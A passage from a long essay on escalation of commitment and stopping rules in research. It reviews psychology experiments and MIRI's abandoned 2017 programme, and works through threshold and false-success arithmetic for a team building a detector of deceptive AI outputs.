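These results conflict with the earlier ones in two places. Northcraft and Neale found that pointing out the alternatives helped, but Boulding and colleagues found that it didn't help much. In Simonson and Staw's experiment, people apparently wrote their own minimum targets, and these worked, but the executives' own rules did not. The executives may have written lenient rules, or written reasonable ones and then found grounds for an exception. According to Pala and colleagues, Boulding's team concluded that managers distort information to justify their commitment, and that escalation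 persists when managers believe they can control the uncertainties. An alignment researcher who thinks she can fix the bug next week is in a similar position.

In a gambling experiment reported in *An Experimental Analysis of the Prize–Probability Tradeoff in Stopping Problems*, Antler and Arad had people commit in advance to the gain and the loss at which they would leave a series of lotteries. A small share consistently chose to hold out for a bigger gain than the loss they would accept, but a larger share chose to leave after a modest gain and tolerate a bigger loss. The more common choice is appealing because it makes finishing ahead likely. If you bet $1 at a time on a fair coin and stop when you are either $1 ahead or $9 behind, you will finish ahead 90% of the time, but your average winnings are still zero.

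A researcher could do something similar by setting an easy target for success and a very low threshold for failure. She would probably succeed, but it wouldn't mean much. To guard against this, she could ask a colleague to propose the threshold, or take it from something outside the project, such as the score at which another team would use the detector. This is closer to the predetermined rule that worked with executives, although that result doesn't show which outside source is best.

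### If-then plans

*Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) tested a simpler kind of commitment, in which people decide beforehand what they will do if they get bad news. The 183 participants in Hamburg took what they believed was a general-knowledge test. The researchers had them choose to see one, two or three questions per screen and justify the choice in writing, because earlier research had found that this makes people reluctant to change course.

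Some participants then repeated the goal "I will only work with the best strategy!" to themselves. Others repeated the goal and added a plan to respond to disappointing feedback by either switching strategy or thinking about how their current strategy had been going. A control group did neither.

After 20 screens, all participants read that they had done rather poorly on the first ten, and could keep or change their strategy. They had already seen their results on the last ten, where half the participants appeared to score on nine screens and the other half on only one. The researchers had made up all of these results. The table shows how many people in each group changed strategy.

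| | No plan | Goal only | Plan to switch | Plan to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent results got worse | 39% | 39% | 58% | 70% |
| Recent results improved | 32% | 36% | 57% | 35% |

The goal alone made almost no difference. It is equivalent to a team promising in its research proposal to drop the approach if it isn't working. People who had planned to switch did so more often, whether their recent results were good or bad. Those who had planned to reflect switched often when their results were getting worse, but not when they were improving.

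A plan to reflect may be better, depending on how well the recent trend predicts future results. The strategies had no effect on the results, so it is hard to say who made the right choice. The disappointing feedback put participants at the 65th percentile, ahead of most previous test-takers, so keeping the strategy was defensible. With about 23 people in each group, the percentages are imprecise.

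In a follow-up, Henderson and colleagues had 48 people in New York imagine that their boss had criticised them for arriving late, then rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to change their way of getting to work. With no time limit, the ratings were nearly the same for people with a plan to switch (4.50) and people with a plan to reflect (4.58). With 5.5 seconds to answer, the ratings were 6.67 and 4.08. A research team facing a conference deadline might therefore do better with a fixed rule than with a plan to think, although a deadline is much less extreme than 5.5 seconds. The follow-up had no group without a plan, so it can't show that either plan was better than none.

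The detector team's condition combines both kinds of plan. The team stops if the score is below 0.85 and takes another look if it is borderline.

Nobody appears to have independently replicated the results for minimum targets, predetermined rules or these if-then plans. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists only one attempt to replicate Simonson and Staw's work, and it concerned accountability. Henderson's team got similar results in a pilot study, but that isn't an independent replication. The case for stopping conditions therefore rests partly on a few older experiments and partly on reasoning.

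### Where to put the threshold

The detector's true score is the fraction of outputs it would classify correctly if the team could test it on an unlimited supply of similar ones. A score measured on 140 outputs has a standard error of about 0.03, so it will fall within 0.03 of the true score roughly two-thirds of the time.

If the true score is 0.90, a result below 0.85 requires bad luck of at least

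(0.90 − 0.85) / 0.03 = 1.67 standard errors,

which happens about 5% of the time. If the true score is only 0.82, the team will get a result below 0.85 unless it has good luck of at least one standard error, so it will stop about 84% of the time. The other 16% of the time, it will continue with a detector that is no better than the baseline.

Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other:

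| Stop below | Chance of stopping a detector truly at 0.90 | Chance of continuing with one truly at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1% | 37% |
| 0.85 | 5% | 16% |
| 0.87 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 0.4% |

The last row shows why the target and the stopping threshold should differ. A team that stops whenever it misses its target of 0.90 will abandon half of the detectors that are exactly as good as it hoped.

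The best threshold depends on how common good detectors are and how harmful each error is. If 30 of 100 such projects produce a detector truly at 0.90 and the other 70 produce one at 0.82, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.87 stops about 3.3 more of the good projects and 7.8 more of the bad ones. The change is worthwhile only if losing a good detector is less than about 2.3 times as harmful as continuing with a bad one. If a good detector would be very valuable, the team should keep the lower threshold, even though it will waste some time.

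It is better to base stopping conditions on the current project than on what went wrong in the last one. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that wrongly persisting with a project and wrongly abandoning one had different effects on escalation in the next project. A lab that has just abandoned a good idea may well, for that reason alone, set the threshold for continuing its next project too low.

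A larger test reduces both errors. With 560 outputs instead of 140, the standard error halves to 0.015, and a threshold of 0.86 would make each error less than 1% likely. But labelled examples of deception may be expensive, so the detector team's condition uses a two-stage test in which only borderline detectors need the 600 new outputs. A detector stuck at 0.82 then has less than a 1% chance of passing both stages, while the chance of wrongly stopping one at 0.90 stays at about 5%.

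These calculations only account for chance in the choice of test outputs. Retraining the detector from a different random starting point may also change its score, and a larger test won't reduce that variation. The team could train three copies and average their scores, but it should say so in advance, or it will be tempted to report the best of the three.

### Stopping when the budget runs out

A budget limit is easier to write than a target, because the team doesn't have to predict what a good result looks like. People also seem to stick to budgets, sometimes too rigidly. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, hypothesized that people set a mental budget for a type of expense, track their spending against it and stop when it runs out, so past spending can lead them to abandon good projects. His evidence included a laboratory study with real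 money.

For example, the detector team might reach the end of its eight weeks with a training run that needs four more days. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the run will produce something worth ten days of work. Four days would then buy an expected

0.5 × 10 = 5 days' worth of results,

so the team should finish the run, assuming its next project would lose nothing more than those four days by waiting. A team that treated the eight weeks as a fixed limit would stop instead.

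Henderson and colleagues take a more positive view, citing Heath's work and a later study of budgets as signs that deciding in advance can help people stop. Both views could be right, since a limit that people obey will end good projects as well as bad ones. One compromise is to require a new forward-looking comparison when the team reaches the limit. If it favours continuing, the team gets a new budget of a stated size.

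### How stopping conditions fail

Teams can undermine a stopping condition by redefining the target after seeing the results. Suppose a team agrees to stop work on a deception detector unless it reaches 0.90 accuracy on 140 test outputs. The detector scores 0.83 overall, but someone notices that it scores 0.93 on outputs about medicine, and the final report describes a promising detector of medical deception. That description might be right, but if the test outputs fall into ten equal categories, a detector with a true accuracy of 0.82 in every category has about a 95% chance of reaching 0.90 in at least one of them.

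People may change their stopping conditions without intending to cheat. In the two experiments in *Stopping Criteria in Sequential Choice* (1996), participants gathered information about several options and decided when they knew enough to choose. Of 26 people, 21 significantly changed their stopping criteria as they went along. The researchers had expected people to respond to the cost of information and to their progress so far, and responding to cost can be sensible. Still, a criterion that someone keeps only in their head is likely to change.

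A final report that features a measure missing from the original plan is a sign that the team has redefined success. The team can address this by reporting the original measure first and testing any new claim on new data. Some changes are legitimate, such as correcting wrong test labels. If the team would have made the same change after a high score, it should make the correction and then rescore both the detector and the baseline.

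Extensions can also become automatic. A team that misses its target asks for two more weeks, then another two, and eventually continues without asking. Each extension gives a bad detector another chance to pass by luck. If the team tests a detector stuck at 0.82 on a fresh set of 140 outputs each time, it has a 16% chance of reaching 0.85 on the first test, but a 50% chance of doing so at least once in four tests. Repeated extensions of the same length, for the same reason, are a warning sign. The team can guard against this by allowing one extension in the original condition, stating what it is for, and stopping by default unless someone argues for more time.

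Sometimes the team meets its target because the test was too easy. If the deceptive outputs in the test happen to be longer than the honest ones, a detector can score well by judging length. The team should suspect this if a trivial rule, such as flagging everything over 200 words, scores nearly as well as the detector. The team can try a few such rules before work starts, and ask the colleague who runs the test to include kinds of deception that the detector hasn't seen.

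A target can also be too easy for the detector's intended use. Suppose the detector correctly classifies 90% of honest outputs and 90% of deceptive ones, and one output in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 10,000 outputs, it will catch 9 of the 10 deceptive ones but also flag 999 honest ones. A team that wants people to check every flagged output would do better to set a limit on false alarms than a target for overall accuracy.

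Exploratory work may have no sensible target yet. A team trying to find out whether a model's internal computations differ at all when it deceives someone has no baseline to beat. If nobody can explain why the target is 0.90 instead of 0.75, the number is probably arbitrary, and the team may abandon a good idea or pursue whatever raises the score. Pala and colleagues also object that fixing a stopping condition in advance can interfere with diagnosing problems as the work proceeds.

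They tested an alternative with business students, who imagined being on the board of a supermarket chain and having supported a discounting strategy. After bad news about the strategy, the students decided how much of €1 million to invest in it. Those who got no help invested €624,000 on average, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of important factors to monitor and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how such factors affect one another. Only the diagram made a statistically significant difference compared with no help, and the overall comparison of the three groups narrowly missed significance.

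An exploratory team can still write down a question, a budget and the assumptions that have to hold for the idea to work. For instance, it might allow three weeks to find out whether a simple classifier can distinguish honest from deceptive outputs using the model's internal computations. The team would then either stop or use what it had learned to propose a numerical target for the next stage. If it asks for another three weeks without a target, it should have to name the assumption it is still testing and the result that would make it give up.

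## Projects that always seem close to working

A stopping date is easy to ignore when a project seems nearly finished. In experiments, people are much more willing to keep funding a project that is 90% complete than one that is 10% complete, while the amount already spent makes surprisingly little difference. Being close to done is often a good reason to continue, because finishing costs little more. In research, though, nobody knows exactly how much work remains, and a method that doesn't work will still occasionally produce a good-looking result.

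### Separating progress from spending

In 1990 Howard Garland repeated Arkes and Blumer's study of an unfinished plane, using five levels of past spending. People became steadily more willing to continue as the amount rose, which looked like strong evidence for the sunk-cost effect. But Conlon and Garland (1993) point out in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* that both studies had the same flaw, which was that progress rose along with spending.

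A project that has cost more isn't necessarily closer to completion. Conlon and Garland describe a manager who has spare money to put into one of two projects. A five-year project has cost $12 million and is about half finished, while a nine-month project has cost $200,000 and has one month to go. Someone swayed by sunk costs would favour the $12 million project, while someone who likes to see things finished would favour the smaller one.

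To separate the two influences, Conlon and Garland asked 582 business students to decide about a company's $10 million project to develop a sonar-scrambling material for submarines. Students read that the company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and that the work was 10%, 50% or 90% complete. The researchers used every combination of these figures, and left out one or both for some students. Each student gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would authorise the next $1 million.

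The average was 60% when the project was 10% complete, 64% when it was half complete and 72% when it was 90% complete. Past spending had no significant effect, with averages of 62%, 68% and 65% when $1 million, $5 million and $9 million had already been spent.

Conlon and Garland also asked about spending all of the remaining money, and here the students did seem to show a sunk-cost effect. The average probability of spending it was 37% for those who had spent $1 million and 60% for those who had spent $9 million. However, the first group would have had to commit another $9 million, while the second had only $1 million left to spend.

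A second experiment, with 226 students, dealt with this problem. Where the story mentioned a budget, the company had spent either $1 million out of $10 million or $9 million out of $18 million, so $9 million was always left. The sunk-cost effect disappeared on every measure, but the completion effect remained, at about d = 0.75. The same figures imply that having spent $9 million instead of $1 million had an effect between d = −0.3 and d = 0.2, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.44 that Roth and colleagues found for project decisions.

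Sunk costs do sometimes matter. In Petrov and colleagues' engineering competition, past spending made a clear difference even though both projects would take the same resources to finish. Perhaps people distinguish sharply between investing something and investing nothing, but not between investing $1 million and $9 million. Everyone in Conlon and Garland's second experiment had already spent at least $1 million.

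Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, found the completion effect among bank managers, MBA students and Chinese graduate students, again without the usual sunk-cost effect, so it isn't limited to American business undergraduates. It also fits what happened at the Vancouver world's fair, where organisers scrapped some unstarted construction projects because the builders clearly couldn't finish them in time for the opening.

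### When being close is a good reason

Wanting to finish a project that is 90% complete may be perfectly sensible. Suppose a research project has a 50% chance of producing a result worth 10 units, and the team's best alternative earns 1 unit per week. With two weeks of work left, finishing the project earns an expected

0.5 × 10 / 2 = 2.5 units per week,

so the team should finish. With eight weeks left, it earns only 0.5 × 10 / 8 = 0.625 units per week, so the team should switch. Everything depends on how much work is left.

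The students in Conlon and Garland's second experiment don't seem to have made this calculation. You can estimate the remaining cost of each version of the project by assuming that the rest of the work will cost as much per percentage point as the work so far.

| Spent so far | Complete | Estimated cost to finish | Probability of spending the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90% | $0.1 million | 59% |
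| $9 million | 90% | $1 million | 58% |
| $1 million | 10% | $9 million | 40% |
| $9 million | 10% | $81 million | 39% |

Students were almost as willing to fund a project that needed another $81 million as one that needed $9 million, though the first is a far worse prospect. They seem to have responded to the percentage completed. Conlon and Garland admit that some of these combinations are strange, since spending $9 million to complete 10% of a project suggests terrible management. Students may not have thought hard about what the numbers implied.

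Boehne and Paese (2000), in *Deciding Whether to Complete or Terminate an Unfinished Project*, asked participants whether to finish a property development and told them its probable sale price, so they could work out whether finishing it made economic sense. Participants were much more willing to continue when the development was nearly complete, even when finishing it was uneconomic. Past spending had almost no effect. If a building needs another $2 million of work and will then sell for $1.5 million, the owner should leave it unfinished, however close it is to completion (assuming the site has no other cost or value).

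Conlon and Garland suggest that people's goals change during a project. A company starts a project to make money, but after a while the people in charge mainly want to finish it, and this desire grows as the end approaches. They offer this as speculation, and their experiments didn't measure anyone's goals. Something similar could easily happen in a research group. A team might begin by asking whether its method detects deception better than existing ones, and a few months later ask how soon it can submit the paper.

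### Why the last tenth takes so long

The students in these experiments knew how complete their project was because the company's engineers had told them. Software teams often don't know. Wang describes a "90% complete syndrome", in which people falsely believe that they have already put in most of the money, time and effort that a project needs. Software is intangible, so it is hard to estimate how much of the work is done. Unlike a half-built bridge, a half-built program may look much like a nearly finished one.

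A team can get into this position while reporting its progress honestly. Suppose it starts with a list of 10 tasks, and every five tasks it finishes reveal four more. It will have to complete

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 tasks.

Suppose a project starts with a list of 10 tasks, and the team discovers an average of 0.8 new tasks for each one it completes. The project will take 50 tasks in total. After 25 tasks, the team is halfway through the work, but its list has grown to only 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 30 tasks, so it reports that the project is 83% complete. After 40 tasks it reports 95%, with a fifth of the work still to do.

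Machine-learning projects often grow because the team can't see one problem until it has solved the one before it. For example, a team gets its model to train properly, and the first sensible results reveal a fault in the evaluation. Once the team has fixed the evaluation, it notices that nobody tuned the baseline.

A score can create the same impression. The team from the previous section wants its detector of deceptive outputs to reach 0.90, and the existing method scores 0.82. Suppose the detector's true score starts at 0.82 and the gap to 0.90 halves every four weeks. The score will be 0.86 after four weeks, 0.88 after eight and 0.89 after twelve. The detector will be closer to the target at every review, but on this path it will never get there. The team would be better off looking at the gains, which shrink from 0.04 to 0.02 to 0.01.

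Expressing the score as a share of the target is even worse. The existing method's score of 0.82 is 91% of the 0.90 target, so a detector that does no better would look about 90% finished on its first day.

### Occasional success

A project that fails every time is probably easier to give up than one that sometimes works. In learning experiments, animals rewarded only some of the time tend to keep responding longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Goltz (1992), in *A sequential learning analysis of decisions in organizations to escalate investments*, proposed that past experience of reward similarly leads organisations to keep investing in losing strategies.

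Her later experiments and those of another group support this idea. Navarro and Fantino (2007) report in *The Role of Discriminative Stimuli in the Sunk Cost Effect* that people whose investments had paid off some of the time put more imaginary money into a losing venture than people whose investments had always paid off.

People who persist after repeated failures may be interpreting the evidence sensibly. When an investment has always paid off before, a single failure is a sign that something has changed. But an investment that pays off a quarter of the time has about a 24% chance of failing five times in a row even if nothing has changed. The chance of an unbroken run of failures falls below 5% only at 11 failures.

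Navarro and Fantino themselves emphasise a different cause of persistence, the failure to notice when a good bet has turned bad. In their experiment, 68 students pressed a key until they earned an imaginary dollar. This took 10 presses in half of the rounds, 40 in a quarter, and 80 or 160 in the rest. Students couldn't tell in advance how many presses a round would take, but they could press another key at any time to abandon it and start a new one.

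At the start of a round, a student needs 45 presses on average to earn a dollar. If 10 presses bring no reward, the student must be in one of the longer rounds and needs 70 more on average, so starting over is better. A student who always starts over after 10 unrewarded presses will need about 21 presses per dollar, compared with 45 for one who never gives up.

For some students, the text on the screen changed colour after the 10th, 40th and 80th presses. They completed an average of 35% of the longer rounds, compared with 57% for students whose screen never changed. In an earlier experiment, Navarro and Fantino had given four pigeons the same kind of task, with food as the reward. All four abandoned the long rounds immediately when the key changed colour, but three almost always pecked to the end when it didn't. Diller (2009), in *Effects of response effort, delay, and stimulus changes on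 the sunk-cost effect*, also found that pigeons persisted more when nothing signalled the change.

Of the 39 students who didn't see the colour changes, 14 never used the key for starting over, compared with 2 of the 29 who saw them. If you leave these students out, the averages are almost the same, at 33% and 30%. This comparison is only suggestive, since the colours probably affected who got left out. But the colours seem to have helped mainly by prompting students to try quitting at all.

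Other pigeon experiments complicate both explanations. In one, birds with a history of reward persisted less than birds without it, the opposite of what Goltz's account predicts. In others, birds tended to finish a series of pecks they had started even when switching would have taken fewer pecks, so a failure to notice changes probably doesn't fully explain persistence either.

Research projects resemble the key-pressing task in one respect. An idea may work almost immediately, but if it doesn't, the team may be facing a much longer project than it planned. When this happens, the team gets no signal like the task's red screen, and each failed run looks much like the one before.

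### Reading mixed results

When a project produces both good and bad results, people have to decide how much weight to give each one. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) investigates whether people responsible for a failing investment avoid unwelcome information, or look at it and then discount it.

Schultze and colleagues found little sign that people avoid reports that advise against investing more. In one experiment, 204 students got bad news about a company division and could then read up to six of twelve expert reports. Half of the reports recommended investing more and half advised against it. Students chose almost equal numbers of each, whether they had made the original investment or inherited it. A frequently cited 1987 experiment had suggested otherwise, but it had only 12 people in each group, and Schultze and colleagues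 could not reproduce its result with a much larger sample.

In another experiment, 164 students chose four of eight reports to read and rated their credibility, their relevance and the author's expertise. Schultze and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had no investment decision to make. Students who had made the original investment skewed their ratings towards investing more, by an average of 0.40 points on an 11-point scale, while those who had inherited it showed almost no bias. This bias accounted for part of the extra money the first group invested.

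A shift of 0.40 points is small, and some of it may be reasonable, because someone with good reason to expect a division to recover also has some reason to doubt an expert who disagrees. But small biases like this can accumulate over many results.

Suppose a researcher thinks her method has a 50% chance of working. She then gets two good results, each three times as likely if the method works, and two bad results, each three times as likely if it doesn't. These should cancel out and leave her at 50%. But suppose she blames a possible bug for the bad results and counts each as only 1.5 times as likely if the method doesn't work. Her odds become

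(3 × 3) / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1,

which is a probability of 80%. Four results that were evenly balanced have made her much more confident.

Schultze and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this happens because people pay closer attention to information that conflicts with their views, and so find more faults in it. A machine-learning researcher might spend a day looking for bugs after a bad run but not look for any after a good one. Bugs can also raise scores, for instance when test examples leak into the training data. If she looks for bugs only after bad results, she will fix the ones that lower her scores and leave in the ones that raise them.

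Progress may also make rival methods seem less impressive. In Conlon and Garland's first experiment, students whose project was 90% complete rated a competitor's product as less of a threat than did students whose project was 10% complete (58 versus 67 out of 100). The difference was not significant in their second experiment, so this finding needs more support.

### Lucky runs in machine learning

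A useless machine-learning method will sometimes beat the baseline by luck, because researchers usually try a method with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and model size. Each run also depends on a random seed, a number that determines chance elements such as the model's starting values.

Suppose each configuration of a useless method has a 5% chance of appearing to work. If a team tries 20 configurations, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is

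1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

A team that tries a new batch of 20 every month will therefore have something encouraging to report in about two months out of three. This is the kind of intermittent reward that Goltz had in mind, and the team could keep receiving it for as long as it ran experiments.

One success in 20 runs may be evidence against the method. A useless method will produce exactly one success about 38% of the time. A method that works in a quarter of configurations will do so only about 2% of the time, because it will usually succeed more often. The single success is thus about 18 times as likely if the method is useless. The team is likely to take it as evidence for the method, because they will be looking at the one good run and not at the other 19.

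Still, some methods do work only at a particular learning rate, and a rerun can help to identify them. If the team reruns the successful configuration on fresh random seeds, a fluke has only a 5% chance of repeating itself. Suppose that 10% of such isolated successes are real, and that a real one has an 80% chance of repeating. After one successful rerun, the probability that the success is real rises to

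(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64.

After a second successful run, the probability that the result is real is about 97%. A failed rerun is somewhat less conclusive, since a real success will fail to repeat 20% of the time. But a team that tries another seed after each failure will eventually get the result it wants.

New seeds don't remove every kind of luck. If the 140 test outputs happen to suit the detector, the detector will benefit each time the team reuses them, and a fluke may repeat far more than 5% of the time. Sharing a test set also means the 20 results are not independent. The chance of at least one false success is then lower than 64%, but false successes tend to occur together. This can mislead the team, because a method that seems to work in eight of 20 configurations looks robust.

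### Checks a team can run

A few easy-to-keep records can help a team tell whether it is really getting closer. The case for them rests mostly on the arithmetic above, since there is no direct evidence that they improve research teams' decisions.

Every week or two, someone logs the date when the team expects to finish. The table shows what the logs for two projects might look like after a month.

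| Date of prediction | Project A will finish in | Project B will finish in |
|---|---|---|
| Week 8 | Week 12 | Week 12 |
| Week 10 | Week 13 | Week 14 |
| Week 12 | Week 14 | Week 16 |

Both projects are late. Project A's estimate of the remaining work has fallen from four weeks to two, so at this rate the project will finish around week 16. Project B's team has been working too, but its estimate has stayed at four weeks, and without the log the team might not notice. When the team reviews the project, the missed dates should also affect its estimate of the chance of success.

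It also helps to record how many new tasks the team discovers for every task it finishes. If it discovers nearly as many as it finishes, having "only three things left to do" is little evidence that the project is almost done.

A team can record every configuration it tries, including those it abandons after a quick look, and report the total alongside any good result. "It beat the baseline in 1 of 20 configurations" gives a colleague a much better idea of the evidence than "it beats the baseline with a lower learning rate". The count should include changes to the data, the prompts and the scoring rule, since each is another chance to produce a good result by luck.

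The team could instead demand stronger evidence from each attempt. Keeping the chance of at least one false success at 5% over 20 independent attempts would require a false-positive rate of about 0.26% per attempt. A test that strict will miss many modest but real improvements. It is usually better to use the ordinary test as a first filter and spend the saved effort on rerunning the attempts that pass.

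Before starting, the team sets aside some labelled outputs that nobody looks at or uses to choose settings. When a configuration appears to work, the team fixes its settings, retrains it on several new seeds and tests every copy on these outputs. It should also test the baseline on them, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. If the detector's advantage over the baseline shrinks from 0.07 to 0.01, most of the apparent progress was probably luck. Once the team uses these outputs to choose its next configuration, it will need new ones for the next test.

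## Attachment to a research agenda and the cost of giving it up

A team can see from a log of missed dates that it isn't getting closer to finishing, but the log doesn't make stopping any easier for the person whose idea the project was. Researchers often build their careers on a research agenda, a line of related projects based on a shared assumption about what will work. If they give it up, they may lose their reputation, their funding and some of their confidence. Experiments suggest that people persist longer when they set the goal themselves and when failure reflects badly on them. Some remedies may make stopping less painful, but there is little evidence for them, and the wrong kind of reassurance can make people persist longer.

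### What ties a researcher to an agenda

The most direct evidence is about whether people escalate more when the idea was their own. In 2024 Lee and colleagues published two experiments with 208 people, who pursued goals they had set themselves, been assigned or inherited. According to a summary in a review by Nickel and colleagues, escalation was highest for self-set goals, lower for assigned goals and lowest for inherited ones. Responsibility for the decision did not explain the differences, though prior preference might.

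The founder of a research agenda has set her own goal, a new employee may be assigned one, and a student who takes over a half-finished project inherits one. If the results carry over to research groups, the three would tend to disagree about whether to continue, even after seeing the same data.

People also seem to persist with projects that suit their professional outlook. Nickel and colleagues also summarise four experiments with 460 people, in which escalation was more likely when the project matched the person's outlook, for example when someone oriented towards research and development was deciding about an exploratory project. The match affected how people updated their beliefs. A researcher might therefore sincerely find a null result less damaging when the project suits her outlook.

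There is less evidence about the effect of being publicly known for an idea. *Essays on Management Accounting* (Sabel, 2025) describes a study in which Heng and colleagues assured decision-makers that their superior would not think less of them if the project turned out badly. The assurance reduced escalation, so people seem to worry about how failure will look. But one superior's opinion is very different from a reputation across a field, so it is only a plausible guess that a researcher known for one method will find that method harder to give up.

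The claim that funding keeps researchers attached to an agenda also rests mostly on argument. The closest evidence is a field study by Valéau and colleagues, who followed 85 people for 18 months. According to Nickel and colleagues, long-term instrumental commitment (roughly, staying because of what one would gain or lose) predicted long-term persistence by itself, while emotional commitment did so only in combination with it. This suggests that money and position may hold people longer than love of an idea, although an observational study can't establish why they stayed.

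Funding can also make it rational for a researcher to continue when the field would be better off if she stopped. In the first section's example, continuing was worth 1.5 units and switching was worth 2.0. Suppose that her grant pays only for the current project, and that losing it would hurt her as much as losing 1 unit. Switching is then worth

2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 unit to her,

so she should continue if she considers her own interests. She hasn't made a mistake, and a lecture on sunk costs wouldn't change her mind. The funder could solve the problem by letting her take the grant to another project.

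Finally, researchers may find it hard to stop because they believe the stakes are high. Vohs, Park and Schmeichel (2013), in *Self-Affirmation Can Enable Goal Disengagement*, note that people may be particularly reluctant to give up valuable goals. But high stakes favour the current project only if the alternative would do less about the same problem. If preventing an AI disaster makes every result 1,000 times more valuable, the value of continuing rises from 1.5 units to 1,500 and the value of switching rises from 2 to 2,000, so switching is still better. A researcher could miss this because abandoning her method may feel like abandoning the problem.

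Hope may also matter. In a simulation with 66 teams, also covered in Nickel and colleagues' review, shared hope increased escalation more than shared fear reduced it. An alignment team that thinks its work might avert a catastrophe presumably feels a lot of both hope and fear.

### When failure feels personal

Vohs and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Brockner and colleagues for the idea that people are reluctant to give up a goal when doing so would hurt their self-image. Brockner's team studied feedback that threatens a person's identity. A researcher who thinks of herself as having good ideas about detecting deception may take her detector's score of 0.83 as a judgement on herself as well as on the detector.

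Zhang and Baumeister (2006) similarly argue in *Your Money or Your Self-Esteem* that threats to self-esteem can trap people in costly, losing endeavours. According to Vohs and colleagues' summary, threats such as negative feedback make people more inclined to put time and resources into a losing course of action. Both papers predate the large replications of Staw's experiment, in which people invested less after bad news, so it would be wise to repeat their studies before relying on them.

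Failure can also push people to work harder at whatever they failed at. Brunstein and Gollwitzer, in *Effects of Failure on Subsequent Performance*, studied students who were committed to becoming physicians. Those who failed a task that supposedly reflected on them as future physicians did better on the next task of that kind, but worse on an unrelated one. A researcher whose main method has just failed might likewise work harder on another version of it and neglect her other work. Whether this is good depends on whether the method can be made to work.

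A growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities, can also prolong failing projects, though schools and employers often encourage it. In three experiments with 351 people, published in 2021, Lee and colleagues found that it increased escalation of commitment. Nickel and colleagues reported that people with a growth mindset expected to feel less regret and thought success more likely, with some signs of a stronger effect when the technology was unfamiliar.

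Alignment researchers usually work with unfamiliar technology. Their confidence that they can learn may also be correct, since a researcher who learns to train models properly has a better chance of success. But her results should improve as she learns. If she has become much more skilled over six months and the detector still can't beat the baseline, lack of skill was probably not the main problem.

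### A research programme that its leaders gave up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation, was unusually candid about ending one of its own research programmes. The programme began in 2017 as a set of new research directions that relied much more on hands-on programming than MIRI's earlier projects.

Modern AI systems learn mainly by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's numbers to reduce its errors. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, was most excited about trying to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on this kind of machine learning. The wider programme included a search for new foundations for optimisation and for parts of cognition that people could easily understand. MIRI kept most of this work private.

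In December 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was very hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong.

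Soares gave one forward-looking reason for stopping. He thought alignment researchers needed a solution before anyone built AI with general, human-level abilities. If a project was moving too slowly to meet that deadline, he thought it was better to give up and try something with a real chance. His belief that the stakes were high therefore counted in favour of stopping.

Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others began exploring different ideas. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described this as scaling back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed. MIRI was also running other research programmes, including mathematical work that it published. It received about $6.4 million in donations that year and decided to postpone making its case to donors until its plans were firmer.

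By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and outreach. One commenter on its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could make the change. Another praised the organisation's humility, which suggests that admitting failure can earn a researcher some respect, at least from sympathetic readers.

The results of MIRI's 2017 programme were disappointing by the end of 2019. MIRI carried on for another year, and then its leaders concluded that the programme had largely failed. A team that reasoned perfectly could have done the same, so these events alone don't show escalation of commitment.

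Suppose a team starts with a 10% chance of a result worth 100 units, and its best alternative is worth 5. These numbers are invented and are not based on MIRI's estimates. Suppose also that a disappointing year is twice as likely if the project will never work as it is if the project will eventually work. Each disappointing year then halves the odds of success.

| | Chance of success | Value of continuing | Better choice |
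|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10 units | Continue |
| After one disappointing year | 5.3% | 5.3 units | Continue |
| After two disappointing years | 2.7% | 2.7 units | Switch |

The team is right to start, to continue after the first bad year, and to stop after the second, even though it was 90% likely to fail from the beginning. An outsider who sees two disappointing years followed by failure can't tell this team from one that carried on out of pride.

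To show that MIRI escalated its commitment, someone would need to know what its researchers had learned by 2019 and what else they could have done. What they had learned is hard to establish because the work was private. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals. If they were right, they had little to switch to, which made continuing more reasonable. But they might have underrated the alternatives because they were attached to their own approach. Forecasts from 2017 of which results they expected, and by when, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

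The rescue attempts are just as hard to interpret. Continuing to work on a project that has largely failed could be a sign of attachment, but since Soares didn't know why the project had failed, it was also reasonable for a few people to check whether poor execution was the cause. MIRI acknowledged that checking would take time away from the search for better plans.

This case shows that researchers can sometimes give up their agendas, even when they started the work themselves and believe a great deal depends on it, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

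### Reassurance that helps and reassurance that backfires

If people persist because failure threatens their self-image, one remedy is to remind them that they have other things to be proud of. Psychologists call this self-affirmation. Typically, someone thinks or writes about a value that matters to them, such as friendship or religion, so that a failure elsewhere seems less important.

*The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues, 2008) tested this with Staw's scenario about a company with two divisions. In one experiment, 56 American students decided how to divide the second $20 million. Students who had chosen the failing division gave it an average of $8.58 million if they had first filled in a questionnaire about their most important value, and $12.55 million if the questionnaire was about their least important value.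 Students who had inherited the failing division and filled in no questionnaire gave it $10.20 million.

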